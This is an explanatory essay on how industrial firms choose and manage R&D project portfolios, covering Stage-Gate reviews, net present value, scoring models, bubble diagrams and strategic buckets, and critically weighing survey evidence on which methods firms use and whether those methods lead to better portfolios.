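# How industrial firms manage research and development portfolios in practice

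## The choice a firm faces when it funds research and development

Industrial firms fund research and development (R&D) to create new products, improve old ones and find cheaper ways of making them. The work is divided into projects, each with a team, a budget and an intended result, and most firms have more projects available than they can fund. Portfolio management means repeatedly deciding which projects to start, continue, speed up, slow or stop, considering them all together under one budget. The term comes from investment, but R&D projects only loosely resemble a fund manager's shares because an unfinished product, unlike a share, has no daily price. Its value can be based only on estimates of future cash flows, as Lint and Pennings (2002) point out in *The V-Shaped Value Evolution of R&D Projects*.

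A business unit that makes paints and coatings might have twenty candidate projects and money for eight. A few are small jobs, such as developing a cheaper pigment. Others would take the unit into markets where it has never sold anything. Several already have staff working on them and a manager who has promised results. Even if all twenty cost the same, there are 125,970 ways to pick eight. In *Dynamic Portfolio Selection of NPD Programs Using Marginal Returns*, Loch and Kavadias (2002) attribute the difficulty of defining a best portfolio to this large number of combinations.

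Many firms avoid the choice by approving far more projects than they can staff. In *Unlocking 'Pipeline Gridlock'*, Robert Cooper (2021) describes one such company, which he calls Acme, with 16 major projects active. The project leaders needed 60.7 full-time staff to do the work properly, but Acme had 26. Two projects with executive sponsors took two-thirds of those people, while some others had less than half of one person's time. After ranking all 16 projects, the company kept six and put ten on hold.

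### Why the choice is hard

In *Portfolio Management*, a handbook chapter from around 2001, Cooper and Edgett give four reasons the choice is difficult. Estimates are unreliable, prospects keep changing, projects at different stages compete for the same resources, and those resources are limited and do not move smoothly between projects.

The accuracy of the estimates depends on the kind of project. *New Product Forecasting Benchmarks*, part of a handbook from the Product Development and Management Association (PDMA), a professional body, reports that new-product forecasts were 58% accurate on average one year after launch. The figure was 72% for cost improvements and 40% for products new to the world. These numbers are more than twenty years old, and respondents were reporting on their own forecasts. The pattern is still plausible, and it makes projects harder to rank because the most novel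 ones have the least accurate forecasts. Even at Procter & Gamble, a consumer-goods company with a strong record in product development, forecasts of financial value were off by about a factor of two on average, according to Cooper and Sommer (2023) in *Dynamic Portfolio Management for New Product Development*.

New products also often fail. Knudsen, von Zedtwitz and colleagues surveyed 651 firms in 37 countries for *Best practices in new product development and innovation* (2023) and found that about 60% of new products succeed by the firms' own definitions, a share that has hardly changed since 1990. Cooper and Sommer estimate that a project at the start of development has closer to a 25% chance of success, since many projects never reach the market.

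Projects at different stages are hard to compare even when the teams all use the same method. Lint and Pennings followed 22 projects at Philips Electronics through four milestones, from the initial screen to the hand-over to a business unit. At each milestone the project team filled in a uniform spreadsheet, from which the researchers took the project's expected value at market introduction. The estimates fell by about 25% between the initial screen and the first market analysis and then only partly recovered, whereas estimates that are right on average should not drift up or down. Only 4 of the 22 projects gained in value. Uncertainty about the values shrank over time. On this pattern, a newly screened project would look a third more valuable to a manager than an equally valuable one that had just completed its market analysis. The sample is small, comes from one company and includes only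 projects that survived to the end, although Lint and Pennings argue that adding the failures would make the early estimates look even more inflated.

Firms are often limited more by staff than by money. A chemist cannot take over a software engineer's work, and a person who divides a week among five projects gets little done on any of them. Cooper blames thin staffing for late launches and skipped work, such as the customer research that should come first.

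Managers also learn more about a project as the work proceeds. Cooper and Sommer report that Armstrong, an American maker of ceilings and walls, developed a seamless acoustic ceiling in six rounds of several months each and tested a working prototype with users at the end of every round. Each test gave the company better estimates of likely sales and manufacturing costs, which it would not have had if it had made one final decision at the outset.

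### One project from idea to launch

Firms cope with this by paying for a project in instalments. The best-known scheme is Stage-Gate, a term Cooper coined in the 1980s. It is now a trademark held partly by Cooper, who therefore has a commercial interest in reporting its success. The practice is nonetheless widespread. Of the firms that Knudsen and colleagues surveyed, 36.8% used a cross-functional stage-gate process, the most common kind in the survey.

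Suppose one of the twenty candidates is a self-cleaning coating for building fronts. Cooper's *The Stage-Gate Model* divides a major project into a discovery phase and five stages. During discovery, a chemist proposes the coating. In stage 1, a small team does quick desk research on the market and the chemistry. In stage 2, the team interviews building owners, checks technical feasibility and writes a business case with a financial forecast. Stage 3 is development, where the heavy spending begins, and it ends with a working prototype. In stage 4, painters try the coating on real buildings while the factory makes trial batches. Stage 5 is the launch.

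A gate is a scheduled review, held before each stage, at which managers decide whether a project goes on to that stage. These managers come from the departments that control the people and money the project needs, and for large projects the unit's leadership team joins them from the third gate onwards. They can choose Go, Kill, Hold (the project waits) or Recycle (the team redoes earlier work). Cooper compares the arrangement to poker, where the bets grow as the players see more cards. If the laboratory finds in stage 2 that rain washes the coating off, the firm has paid for two cheap stages but not for development. Cooper argues that a Go should also commit particular people and funds, because otherwise nothing limits how many projects managers can approve.

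A gate meeting is a poor place to decide whether the coating deserves its chemists more than the other nineteen candidates do. Managers decide that at a portfolio review, a periodic meeting, typically quarterly, that compares all active and waiting projects. Cooper and Sommer distinguish gates, which examine individual projects, from reviews, which examine the whole portfolio. At a review, managers ask whether the best projects are getting the most people, whether there are enough people for all active projects, and whether small modifications are crowding out larger work. Decisions at the two kinds of meeting can conflict, as when managers pass a project at its gate in March and stop it at a review in April.

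### Net present value

Most firms start the comparison with money. Net present value is a project's expected future cash flows, discounted to today, minus its costs. Discounting means shrinking a future sum to what it is worth now, since money in hand could earn a return in the meantime. Take a project that costs $1 million today and should bring in $1.5 million three years from now, in a firm that could earn 10% a year elsewhere:

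Value of the receipts today: $1,500,000 ÷ 1.10³ ≈ $1,127,000

Net present value: $1,127,000 − $1,000,000 = $127,000

The textbook rule is to accept every project whose net present value is above zero, and this one narrowly passes. If the receipts arrive a year late, its net present value drops to about $25,000, which is why spreading staff over too many projects costs money even when every project eventually gets finished. If the receipts are a quarter smaller, the average early fall at Philips, it drops to about −$155,000.

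The textbook rule also assumes that the firm can pay for every good project. When the budget is fixed, more projects pass the rule than the firm can fund, so managers have to rank them, and ranking by net present value alone can waste the budget. Cooper and Sommer give an example, simplified from a real portfolio review, of a company they call Clay Products. Six projects needed $2.6 million a quarter, and the budget was $1.5 million. The project with the largest net present value, a drilling fluid worth $5.8 million, needed $1 million a quarter. Funding it and the next most valuable project would have used the entire budget for a combined value of $11.5 million. Clay Products put the drilling fluid and one very small project on hold and funded the other four, which together were worth $14.1 million.

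### Four goals that pull against each other

Managers want more than value from a portfolio. In *Portfolio Management in New Product Development*, a 1997 study of industrial practice, Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt identified three goals: maximum value, the right balance of projects, and a link to business strategy. Cooper and Edgett later added a fourth, the right number of projects.

Value here means the total worth of the projects, usually in financial terms, relative to the resources spent on them. A balanced portfolio deliberately mixes long and short projects, and risky and safe ones, across markets and technologies. Fit with strategy means that spending matches the firm's stated goals, so a company that promises growth through new products but spends its R&D money on maintaining old ones lacks this fit. The number of projects is right when the active ones need no more people and money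 than the firm has.

The first two goals can lead a firm to choose different projects. Suppose the coatings unit has six candidate projects, each costing $1 million, and enough money for three.

| Project | Net present value | Years to launch |
|---|---|---|
| Faster-drying house paint | $5.0 million | 1 |
| Cheaper pigment for house paint | $4.5 million | 1 |
| New colours of house paint | $4.0 million | 1 |
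| Coating for ship hulls | $3.2 million | 3 |
| Self-cleaning coating for building fronts | $3.0 million | 5 |
| Coating for wind-turbine blades | $2.5 million | 4 |

The most valuable set is the top three projects, worth $13.5 million together. All three are house paint projects that launch within a year. After that the unit has nothing new to sell, and a rival's price cut on house paint would reduce the value of all three projects at once. Replacing the new colours with the ship coating lowers the total by about 6%, to $12.7 million. With forecasts as inaccurate as those above, nobody could be very confident that the first set is worth more.

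Cooper and Edgett point out that the portfolio with the highest net present value may consist mostly of short-term, low-risk projects or depend too heavily on one market. Firms do seem to have moved toward low-risk projects. In *Where Are All the Breakthrough New Products?*, Cooper (2013) compared portfolios from the 1990s and 2000s and found that incremental improvements had become more common and real innovations rarer, a mix he calls "extremely unbalanced".

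Whether a firm should treat balance as a separate goal when choosing projects depends largely on how much its estimates of their value leave out. On a strict reading of finance theory, the firm has little reason to do so if each estimate includes all of a project's benefits. It should choose the projects with the highest total value, and shareholders can spread their risks by also owning other companies. But the estimate for a ship coating, for example, seldom includes the later products it would make possible or what the firm would learn about an unfamiliar market.

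### Five families of methods

Firms use five main kinds of methods to choose among projects. Financial methods select or rank projects by a monetary measure such as net present value, return on investment or payback time (how long a project takes to earn back its cost). Mathematical optimization computes the set of projects or budget shares that maximizes a stated objective under stated constraints. A scoring model is a weighted sum of ratings on several criteria, which managers use to accept, reject or rank projects. A bubble diagram plots projects as circles, usually by reward and chance of success, with the area of each circle showing spending. With strategic buckets, managers reserve a share of the budget in advance for each type of project, so that only similar projects compete. Financial methods are the most common, and many firms combine several methods.

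People who fund research for reasons other than profit face the same choice. *The Green Book* (2026), HM Treasury's guide to appraising British public spending, defines value for money as the extent to which a proposal optimises social value within a constrained budget. The *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting tells officials to convert future social costs and benefits into present values, much as a firm does with cash. A foundation that funds research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, also has proposals at different stages, few people qualified to carry them out, and results that change its assessment partway through.

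Such a foundation has no sales, whereas a firm finds out within a few years of launch whether a product made money, so industry ought to be a good place to learn which ways of choosing work. But Cooper and Sommer report that members of the Innovation Research Interchange, an association of companies with R&D departments, rated their own ability to pick the right projects and allocate resources to them at 4 out of 10. Most surveys that compare the methods use managers' own ratings of their portfolios, without checking them against what the products earned.

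## Which methods firms use

Academics have offered firms mathematical models for choosing projects since the 1960s. By the early 1970s they had published dozens of articles, most of which treated the choice as an optimization problem. A typical model used each project's expected profit and its staffing and funding needs to compute the most profitable set of projects that the firm had the resources to carry out.

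In 1964 Norman Baker and William Pound reviewed the models proposed up to then for selecting R&D projects and found them largely untested and unused. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues came to a similar view of the articles from the 1960s and 1970s. Few authors had described any attempt to put their methods into practice, and most had written on the subject only once.

Journal articles are a poor guide to what firms do, since a company that built a model for its own use would have little reason to publish it. Interviews and surveys of managers provide better evidence.

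### Interviews with managers

Liberatore and Titus (1983), in *The Practice of Management Science in R&D Project Management*, interviewed 40 people in person at 29 Fortune 500 firms, chosen to cover a mix of industries and regions. The interviewees were heads of R&D budgets and some other senior staff. Liberatore and Titus asked them which techniques they knew and used, how much the techniques affected project decisions, and whether the company had recently changed its techniques or planned to.

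Firms used financial methods heavily to select projects, and interviewees thought these methods strongly influenced the decisions. Some firms also used network models, which help with scheduling by mapping the order in which a project's tasks must happen. No firm used mathematical programming, the family of techniques behind most optimization models, to allocate its R&D resources.

Twenty-nine firms is a small sample. If one large firm in ten had used mathematical programming, a random sample of 29 would still have included no users about 5% of the time, and this sample was not random. The result makes it unlikely that the practice was common among very large firms, which could best afford the specialists, but the sample could have missed a few users. Liberatore and Titus still advised R&D managers to enlist such specialists in building decision support systems, especially for planning several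 projects at once.

Cooper and colleagues identified the three portfolio goals through interviews with 35 leading firms. They studied five of these in depth: the American arm of the chemical company Hoechst, the minerals supplier English China Clay, the Royal Bank of Canada, the British consumer-goods company Reckitt & Colman, and an unnamed maker of high-technology materials. The other 30 firms, most of them North American, described their methods, experiences and results. The researchers chose firms with experience and skill in portfolio management, so the interviews cannot show how common a method was across industry.

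This bias in the sample, however, strengthens the finding on optimization. Firms that had put a lot of time and money into portfolio methods were the most likely to have tried an optimization model, yet Cooper and colleagues found no sign that any of them used mathematical programming or optimization, or was interested in doing so. Every firm had rejected the idea of a black-box model that would rank projects by itself. Managers wanted tools to help them decide.

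The firms' systems differed a great deal, even though many of the managers had read the same books and hired the same consultants. The most popular tools were elaborate scoring models, financial models, and charts such as bubble diagrams. Some firms combined several of them. At Reckitt & Colman, a project first had to meet a list of compulsory criteria, beginning with fit with the company's strategy. It then needed a minimum number of points in a scoring model. Managers also plotted projects on a bubble diagram, with the attractiveness of the concept on one axis and the ease of carrying it out on the other. Managers at another firm saw no need to rank projects and classed them only as active, on hold or dead.

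Many of the firms' portfolio management systems were very new. A consumer-goods company and a materials firm had each set up a task force on portfolio management only a year before the interviews, and both were still in the early stages of introducing their methods. Cooper and colleagues advise readers to treat some of the techniques as experiments. A firm that reported using a method in the mid-1990s may therefore have had little experience with it.

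### A survey of 205 businesses

The same three researchers followed the interviews with a survey to find out how common each method was. Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt (1999), in *New product portfolio management*, describe the sample as 205 American companies. The Industrial Research Institute, which later became the Innovation Research Interchange, helped design and carry out the survey. Esso Chemical Canada and the researchers' own centre at McMaster University funded it, according to the acknowledgements in Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt's *R & D portfolio management best practices* (1997). Because the institute was involved, the sample probably leans towards firms that take portfolio management fairly seriously.

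The researchers recorded every method a business used and which one dominated its decisions. The first two columns below contain Cooper and Edgett's figures. The last column is the second divided by the first, which shows the share of each method's users that relied on it above all others.

| Method | Businesses using it | Businesses where it dominated | Share of its users for whom it dominated |
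|---|---|---|---|
| Financial methods | 77.3% | 40.4% | 52% |
| Strategic methods, such as strategic buckets | 64.8% | 26.6% | 41% |
| Bubble diagrams | 40.6% | 8.3% | 20% |
| Scoring models | 37.9% | 18.3% | 48% |
| Checklists | 17.5% | 2.7% | 15% |

A checklist is a set of yes-or-no questions about a project. The project goes ahead only if the answer is yes to all of them or to some minimum number. Unlike a scoring model, a checklist has no scale, so it records whether a project fits the strategy, for example, but not how well.

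Financial methods rank first on both measures, but the category is broad. It includes payback time, which a manager can quickly work out by hand, and expected commercial value, which requires separate estimates of a project's chances of technical and commercial success. Two firms in the top row could therefore be using very different methods. Convenience probably explains some of the popularity of financial methods. Cooper and Edgett note that project teams usually calculate net present value anyway, for the business case or a capital request, so managers already have a number for ranking projects.

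The first column adds up to 238%, so the average business used about 2.4 of the five methods. Businesses combine methods partly because managers who divide the budget into strategic buckets still need a financial measure, a scoring model or something similar to choose among the projects in each bucket. A business that uses buckets is therefore likely to appear in at least one other row.

Scoring models and bubble diagrams were about equally common, but nearly half of the businesses with a scoring model used it as their dominant method for making decisions, compared with a fifth of those with bubble diagrams. A scoring model produces a ranked list that managers can adjust and then act on, whereas managers using a bubble diagram have to work out the ranking themselves.

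Mathematical optimization does not appear in the table. The shares for dominant methods add up to 96.3%, so if each business named a single dominant method, fewer than 4% relied mainly on anything else, including optimization. The table does not show how many businesses used an optimization model as one input among several, and the interviews are better evidence on that question.

The 1997 working paper, the 1999 article and Cooper and Edgett's handbook chapter all draw on this survey. *Portfolio management for new product development* (Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt, 2001) also draws on it, and again puts financial methods first, followed by strategic methods, bubble diagrams and scoring models. These publications agree because they report the same firms' answers, so their number can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

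### The same questions in Australia

Killen, Hunt and Kleinschmidt (2008), in *Project portfolio management for product innovation*, repeated the North American survey in Australia, reusing part of its questionnaire so that they could compare the answers directly. After a trial with five organisations, they mailed 88 questions to 166 organisations that managed a portfolio of new products, and received 60 valid replies (36%) during 2005. The respondents came from 21 industries, and their median size was $94 million. Half mainly sold services, whereas the North American survey had covered makers of physical products.

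Financial methods were again the most common, used by 77% of respondents. Strategic methods followed at 56%, and portfolio maps, which include bubble diagrams, at 25%. Even fewer respondents used scoring models or checklists. The average respondent used two of the five methods.

| Method | North America | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Financial methods | 77.3% | 77% |
| Strategic methods | 64.8% | 56% |
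| Bubble diagrams and other portfolio maps | 40.6% | 25% |

With only 60 replies, each Australian figure has a margin of error of 11 to 13 percentage points, even if the organisations that answered were typical. The near-identical figures for financial methods are therefore partly luck, and the nine-point gap in strategic methods could easily be chance. The gap in maps is less likely to be chance, and Killen and colleagues' comparison of service organisations with makers of physical products may help explain it. The two groups used much the same number and types of methods, but the makers of physical products were more likely to decide in group meetings and to use maps in those meetings. A sample that is half services would then show less use of maps.

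Service organisations and makers of physical products used similar broad categories of assessment methods. This is surprising because service organisations took 8 months on average to develop a new product, compared with 17 months for physical products, and shorter projects might call for lighter or more frequent assessment. Service organisations also spent a larger share of their revenue on development.

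Both surveys may well overstate how many firms use formal methods, because a company that chooses its projects by informal discussion has little reason to complete a long questionnaire about portfolio management. The ranking of methods is more reliable than the percentages, because financial methods came first in both surveys and an independent study by Liberatore and Titus had found them in heavy use two decades earlier.

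### How well firms carry out their methods

A count of the firms that use a method does not distinguish a firm that draws a bubble diagram once a year for the board from one whose managers consult it at every portfolio review. Two consultancies, Nolan Norton and Value Creation Associates, tried to measure this difference in PPM Accelerate, a benchmarking project with results published in 2013. Of the 44 organisations that responded, 27 managed R&D portfolios and the others managed projects in areas such as IT and capital investment. Pfizer, Dow, Unilever and Boeing took part, some with several units that were counted separately.

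The consultancies drew up a list of 50 good practices, mostly from earlier benchmarking studies. For each practice, a senior manager in the organisation, usually the person in charge of its portfolio process, answered four questions. Was the practice relevant to the organisation? How important was it, from 1 to 7? How often did the organisation carry it out when it was appropriate, from 0 to 100%? And how well did the organisation do so, compared with what was feasible, again from 0 to 100%? The answers to the last two questions gave a score:

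Practice score = frequency × quality

If the coatings unit applies strategic buckets in 80% of the budget decisions where they would be appropriate, and does so 75% as well as it could, its score is 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. Multiplying the two figures gives middling performers low scores. For example, an organisation that carries out a practice half the time and half as well as possible scores only 25%.

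| Practice | Average score |
|---|---|
| Using a development process with decision gates | 73% |
| Monitoring a mix of financial measures | 66% |
| Using a measure of value aligned with shareholder value | 64% |
| Using strategic buckets to avoid conflicts between unlike projects | 62% |
| Balancing the demand for resources with the supply | 43% |
| Confirming that the projects are enough for the strategy to succeed | 38% |
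| Measuring and managing risks that affect many projects at once | 36% |

Strategic buckets scored 62%, which put them among the ten best-performed practices. The score is an average of how well the organisations used buckets, not the share that used them. Every organisation may have used them fairly well, or most may have used them very well and a few not at all. The score therefore cannot be compared with the 64.8% and 56% from the two surveys.

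The lowest score went to measuring and managing the risks from global variables, such as the oil price, that affect many projects together. A mean-variance model needs this kind of information because it weighs a portfolio's expected return against its variance, which depends on how the projects' outcomes move together. Twenty projects form 190 pairs, each with its own correlation. A firm can reduce the work by estimating how strongly each project responds to a few shared influences, such as oil prices or the amount of new building. The coatings unit's three house paint projects, for example, would all suffer if people stopped moving house. Managers who have never measured this dependence would have to guess at it to run the model. If they assumed that the projects were independent, the model would make the three paint projects together look much safer than they are.

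The consultancies looked for participants to whom portfolio management mattered a great deal, so these organisations were unusually mature in it. Ten came from the pharmaceutical industry, which the consultancies regarded as a leader in the field. Other firms are therefore probably no better at measuring shared risks. All the scores are self-assessments and they varied widely between organisations, so differences of a few points mean little, but the 26-point gap between buckets and shared risks is too large to dismiss. The consultancies also sold advice on portfolio management, so they had some interest in finding room for improvement, but that would not explain why one practice scored lower than another.

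One item on the list, taking explicit steps to maximize the portfolio's return, came close to optimization. An example is using an "efficient frontier", a curve that shows the best return available at each level of risk or spending. The item's average score was in neither the ten highest nor the ten lowest. Some organisations had evidently moved beyond ranking projects one at a time by 2013, but the item is too loosely worded to show whether they computed the best set of projects or ranked projects by value for money and funded them in order until the budget ran out.

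### Surveys since 2012

The Product Development and Management Association has surveyed firms five times since 1990. Markham and Lee (2013) summarize the fourth survey, which covered 453 business units in 24 countries in 2012, in *The Best vs. the Rest*. The tools they mention include payback period, discounted cash flow (the calculation behind net present value), options pricing, strategic buckets, scoring models, bubble diagrams and checklists. Options pricing counts the firm's right to continue or stop a project later as part of the project's value.

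Markham and Lee found that both the most successful firms and the rest used payback period more than any other tool. Earlier surveys had grouped all financial methods into one category, and this finding suggests that much of the financial analysis they counted was of the simplest kind. Payback period ranks a project that recovers its cost in two years above one that takes three, regardless of what either earns afterwards. Markham and Lee split the financial methods into separate tools and give no percentages for them, so their results cannot show whether the overall share of firms using financial methods had risen or fallen since the 1990s.

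The association's 2021 survey, which Knudsen and colleagues report, is larger but even harder to compare. Its portfolio results include only the 506 of 651 respondents who said they had personal knowledge of how their business unit managed its portfolio. These results cover how firms organise portfolio management more than which methods they choose. In 67.3% of business units, an executive was responsible for the portfolio. The portfolio process was highly formal according to 255 respondents and had little formality according to 185. Respondents said by 308 to 121 that the portfolio process was integrated with the development process rather than separate from it, and by 265 to 130 that the portfolio drove the development process rather than the reverse.

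Knudsen and colleagues give no shares for net present value, scoring models, bubble diagrams or any other individual method. Europe and the UK supplied 62% of their respondents and North America only 6%, whereas North American firms had dominated the earlier surveys. The researchers urge caution in comparing their results with those of previous rounds. The series therefore doesn't show whether scoring models have become more common since 1997.

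The Innovation Research Interchange returned to the subject with a new study of portfolio practices and their outcomes. Cooper, Desai and colleagues (2024) present the findings in *Strategies to Improve Portfolio Management of New Products* and argue that portfolio decisions influence both R&D productivity and the success rates of new products. Cooper and Kleinschmidt are among the four authors. Between them, they also worked on the 1997 interviews, the survey of 205 businesses and the Australian survey, so much of what is known about firms' methods rests on the questions and categories of one small group of researchers.

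Cooper and Sommer wrote in 2023 that most firms still use some financial measure to judge a potential new product. Once a project is under way, managers often use other measures. Citing the Project Management Institute, Cooper and Sommer report that between 71% and 85% of businesses judge a project's success by the quality of its work and by whether it keeps to its schedule, budget and scope. Many companies steer the whole portfolio with traffic lights. A green light means that a project is on schedule and continues by default, so a project can stay green even after a rival has taken its market.

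A survey that lists only financial methods, buckets, diagrams, scoring models and checklists will miss this practice. Cooper and Sommer observe that some management teams have no selection system and rely on intuition, and such a survey will miss them too.

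## Whether the methods firms use lead to better portfolios

Financial methods are the most common, but Cooper and colleagues reported in 2001 that, in the survey of 205 businesses, the firms that relied on them most had the worst portfolios overall, as rated by their own managers on six measures. Top performers relied more on strategic methods and scoring models. The finding concerns a firm's dominant method, and a business that calculates net present value for every project but uses strategic buckets to set its budget counts as a user of strategic methods. The result is therefore not evidence against calculating net present value.

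Killen and colleagues reused the six measures in Australia, where managers rated their portfolios from 1 to 5 on each. The averages were nearly identical to those in North America.

| What managers rated | Average in Australia |
|---|---|
| Projects fit the business's objectives and strategy | 3.8 |
| The portfolio contains only high-value projects | 3.3 |
| The breakdown of spending reflects the strategy | 3.2 |
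| Projects are done on time | 3.0 |
| The portfolio has a good balance of projects | 2.9 |
| The number of projects is right for the people, time and money available | 2.6 |

Cooper and Edgett report that, in the North American survey, businesses that relied mainly on financial methods had unbalanced portfolios of lower-value projects that fitted their strategy poorly. Strategic methods and bubble diagrams were associated with balanced portfolios that fitted the strategy. Scoring models seemed best for picking high-value projects, and businesses that used them also had balanced portfolios.

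The low value of the projects is surprising because net present value is supposed to find valuable projects, even if it isn't expected to balance a portfolio. Cooper and Edgett call the result ironic and blame the shortage of reliable financial data early in a project, when managers make the main choices. If they are right, financial criteria should work better later in a project. *Decision Gate 4*, a research summary from the University at Buffalo, provides some support for this. It reports that emphasizing financial criteria from the development gate to the first review after launch has a positive effect on new-product success.

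Cooper and Edgett also report that the best performers used an average of 2.4 methods each, and conclude that no single tool can do everything. But the average for all 205 businesses was also 2.4, so the average number of methods does not set the best performers apart.

*New product portfolio management* sorts the businesses into four groups by how their managers viewed portfolio management, and calls the best group "benchmark" businesses. These had the highest portfolio ratings. They relied less on financial methods and more on strategic ones than the rest did, and were more likely to combine several methods. They also had well-defined procedures that their managers supported, and applied them to every project. Any of these differences could explain the better ratings. Some of the gap also came from the study's design, because managers' opinions determined both the groups and the ratings.

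### The Australian test

Killen and colleagues predicted that, among their 60 organisations, those using financial methods would report higher-value projects, those using strategic methods a better fit to strategy, and those using portfolio maps better balance. The predictions about strategic methods and maps held, but organisations that used financial methods did not report higher-value projects.

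The researchers asked four more questions, about whether new products took the organisation into new markets, new product areas and new technologies, or built on the technologies it already had. These brought the total to ten measures. Strategic methods correlated positively with six of them and maps with four. Financial methods correlated positively with only one, spending that reflected the strategy. They correlated negatively with entry into new product areas, the only significant negative result for any method. Killen and colleagues suggest that established financial methods may undervalue opportunities in unfamiliar areas.

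That explanation is plausible, but the negative result could easily be due to chance. Five methods and ten measures make 50 pairs. Even if the methods made no difference, two or three pairs would be significant at the 5% level by chance, about one of them negative. The ten positive results for strategic methods and maps are less likely to be due to chance.

The lack of a significant link between financial methods and project value is also weak evidence that the methods don't help. About 46 of the organisations used financial methods and 14 did not. With groups of that size, users would have had to rate the value of their projects about 0.6 points higher than non-users for the difference to be significant. The comparison could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

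These comparisons are between organisations that used a method at all and those that did not, whereas the North American claim is about the dominant method. In the Australian survey, as in the North American one, financial methods were more often dominant in organisations with low portfolio ratings than in those with high ones.

### Ratings, launches and money

The North American researchers had assumed that a highly rated portfolio would lead to successful products. Killen and colleagues checked this by asking each organisation what share of its launched products had met its own criteria for success, and how much of its revenue and profit came from products introduced in the past three years.

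The portfolio ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with the share of successful launches, so they account for about 40% of the variation in success rates. In the highest-rated fifth of organisations, 81% of launches succeeded, compared with 40% in the lowest-rated fifth. With 60 organisations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.76.

The ratings had no significant correlation with revenue or profit from new products. A sample of this size would probably miss a correlation below about 0.25, so there may be a weak link, but a correlation as strong as 0.63 would almost certainly have shown up.

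The difference may arise partly because firms set their own criteria for success. Suppose the coatings unit launches ten new shades of house paint, each with a modest sales target, and eight meet it. A rival launches two unfamiliar products and doubles its sales with one, but the other fails. The coatings unit has a success rate of 80% and the rival 50%, but the rival has earned more from its new products. Managers who think well of their firm might also rate both its portfolio and its launches highly, so the two ratings would correlate even without any extra sales.

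Another possible explanation is that differences between industries hid a real effect of good portfolio management on revenue and profit. The organisations came from many industries, which differ a lot in the share of profit they get from new products. That share averaged 28% among makers of physical products and 13% among service organisations.

Killen and colleagues urge caution because of the small sample and the mix of industries, but they call the 0.63 correlation promising and think the relationship may be causal. The results on revenue and profit make a causal relationship hard to accept without better evidence. The correlation is between two judgements made by managers, so it is not much of a guide for a firm that wants to make money from R&D.

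### Whether the methods cause the ratings

At each of the 205 North American businesses, one informant both described the firm's methods and rated its portfolio. A manager who is proud of the firm's system will probably rate its results highly. Some of the measures also nearly repeat the method. For example, a manager who has divided the budget according to the strategy can hardly say that spending ignores the strategy.

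The choice of measures also favours strategic methods. Two of the six measures concern strategy and one concerns balance, the goals that buckets and bubble diagrams serve directly. Ranking by net present value serves only the measure of project value. Financial methods could therefore come last overall even if they were good at identifying valuable projects.

This does not explain why firms that relied on financial methods also gave low ratings for value. Perhaps managers who see a forecast for every project know how poor some of the projects are, while managers who score or plot their projects can more easily think well of them. The surveys cannot test this because they did not compare the ratings with what the projects later earned.

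Kester, Hultink and Griffin (2014), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Antecedents and Outcomes of NPD Portfolio Success*, tried to reduce the problem by questioning two managers in each of 189 Dutch firms. One was a senior manager with authority over portfolio decisions, and the other supplied information for those decisions but had no authority over them. Their answers mostly agreed, but the senior managers had a higher opinion of how quickly their firms made and carried out decisions.

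Kester and colleagues asked whether firms had a complete overview of their projects, set clear priorities and could shift resources quickly. They then asked how valuable and balanced the portfolio was and how well it fitted the strategy. The senior managers also compared their firm with its main competitors on customer satisfaction, profit, and growth in sales and market share.

Firms with a good overview and quick decisions had portfolios that were more valuable, better balanced and a better fit to strategy. Clear priorities were associated with better balance and fit, but not with higher value. Firms with more valuable portfolios did better on all three comparisons with competitors, while fit to strategy was related only to customer satisfaction. Balance seemed to help indirectly, mainly by making the portfolio more valuable, but its overall effect on profit was not statistically significant.

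This is better evidence that a good portfolio matters than the earlier surveys provided, but the raters were not fully separate. The portfolio ratings averaged both managers' answers, so the senior manager's opinion still affected both sides of the comparison. Some questions also overlapped. Part of the value score came from whether the firm had maximized its return in the past and expected to maximize its profits in future, which is close to asking about profit twice. The first statistical model also fitted the data badly, so the researchers removed three of its links and tested it again on the same firms, which means the revised model needs a test on new data.

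The Dutch study also did not compare methods, so its results support managing the portfolio well but do not show which method helps a firm do so. A firm can have a complete overview and move people quickly whether it ranks projects by net present value or with a scoring model.

### Weak firms, clear strategies and formal rules

Poor results could also lead firms to rely on financial methods. If several products have failed, senior managers may insist on a financial case for every later project. A survey taken at that point would find a poor portfolio and a dominant financial method, even though the poor portfolio came first. The Australian finding that weaker organisations were more likely to rely mainly on financial methods is as consistent with this explanation as with the idea that the methods made the portfolios worse.

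A clear strategy might also explain both the choice of method and the better portfolio. Managers need a strategy before they can divide a budget by it. *Benchmarking Best NPD Practices—II*, a later study by Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt, reports that having a new-product strategy is associated with positive performance. Firms that use strategic buckets might therefore do well because they know what they want to achieve, and might do well with another method too.

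The surveys collected data from each firm at a single point in time, so they cannot separate these explanations. Researchers would need to follow firms that changed their dominant method and compare their results before and after the change with those of similar firms that kept the same method. Killen and colleagues recommend detailed case studies, which could at least show whether the poor results or the financial method came first.

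Formal portfolio management may also lead to better portfolios. Jugend, da Silva and colleagues (2016), in *Product portfolio management and performance*, surveyed 71 Brazilian electronics and computer firms, 14% of those they invited. They asked how far each firm used six kinds of methods, how formal its portfolio management was, and how far its departments took part. A formal firm had explicit methods, applied them in the same way to all projects, set clear priorities and had the support of senior management.

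All three factors had some relationship with portfolio performance, but formality accounted for most of that relationship. Jugend and colleagues expected measures such as net present value and payback time to have a significant influence, but did not find one. These results fit the description of the benchmark businesses in North America, which had clear rules and applied them consistently.

The Brazilian study cannot rank the methods, though, because it combined financial methods, market research, maps, scoring models, checklists and diagrams into one factor. Firms that used more methods also tended to be more formal, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The performance ratings came from the same questionnaire, so managers who liked their system could again have rated everything highly. The 11 or so large firms in the sample used more methods and were more formal than the smaller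 ones, yet rated their performance slightly lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Cooper and Edgett themselves write that "the choice of tool may not be that critical". They found that businesses with a systematic process did better than those without one, whichever approach they used. This claim is more modest than the one about financial methods, and the Brazilian results support it better.

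### Small groups and interested researchers

The sample of 205 businesses is reasonably large, but the groups are small when it is divided by dominant method. The percentages work out to about 83 businesses for financial methods, 55 for strategic methods, 38 for scoring models, 17 for bubble diagrams and five or six for checklists. The ratings for bubble diagrams therefore depend on the opinions of about 17 managers. If ratings varied as much within each group as they did across the Australian organisations, a gap of less than about 0.4 points between financial methods and scoring models could be due to chance.

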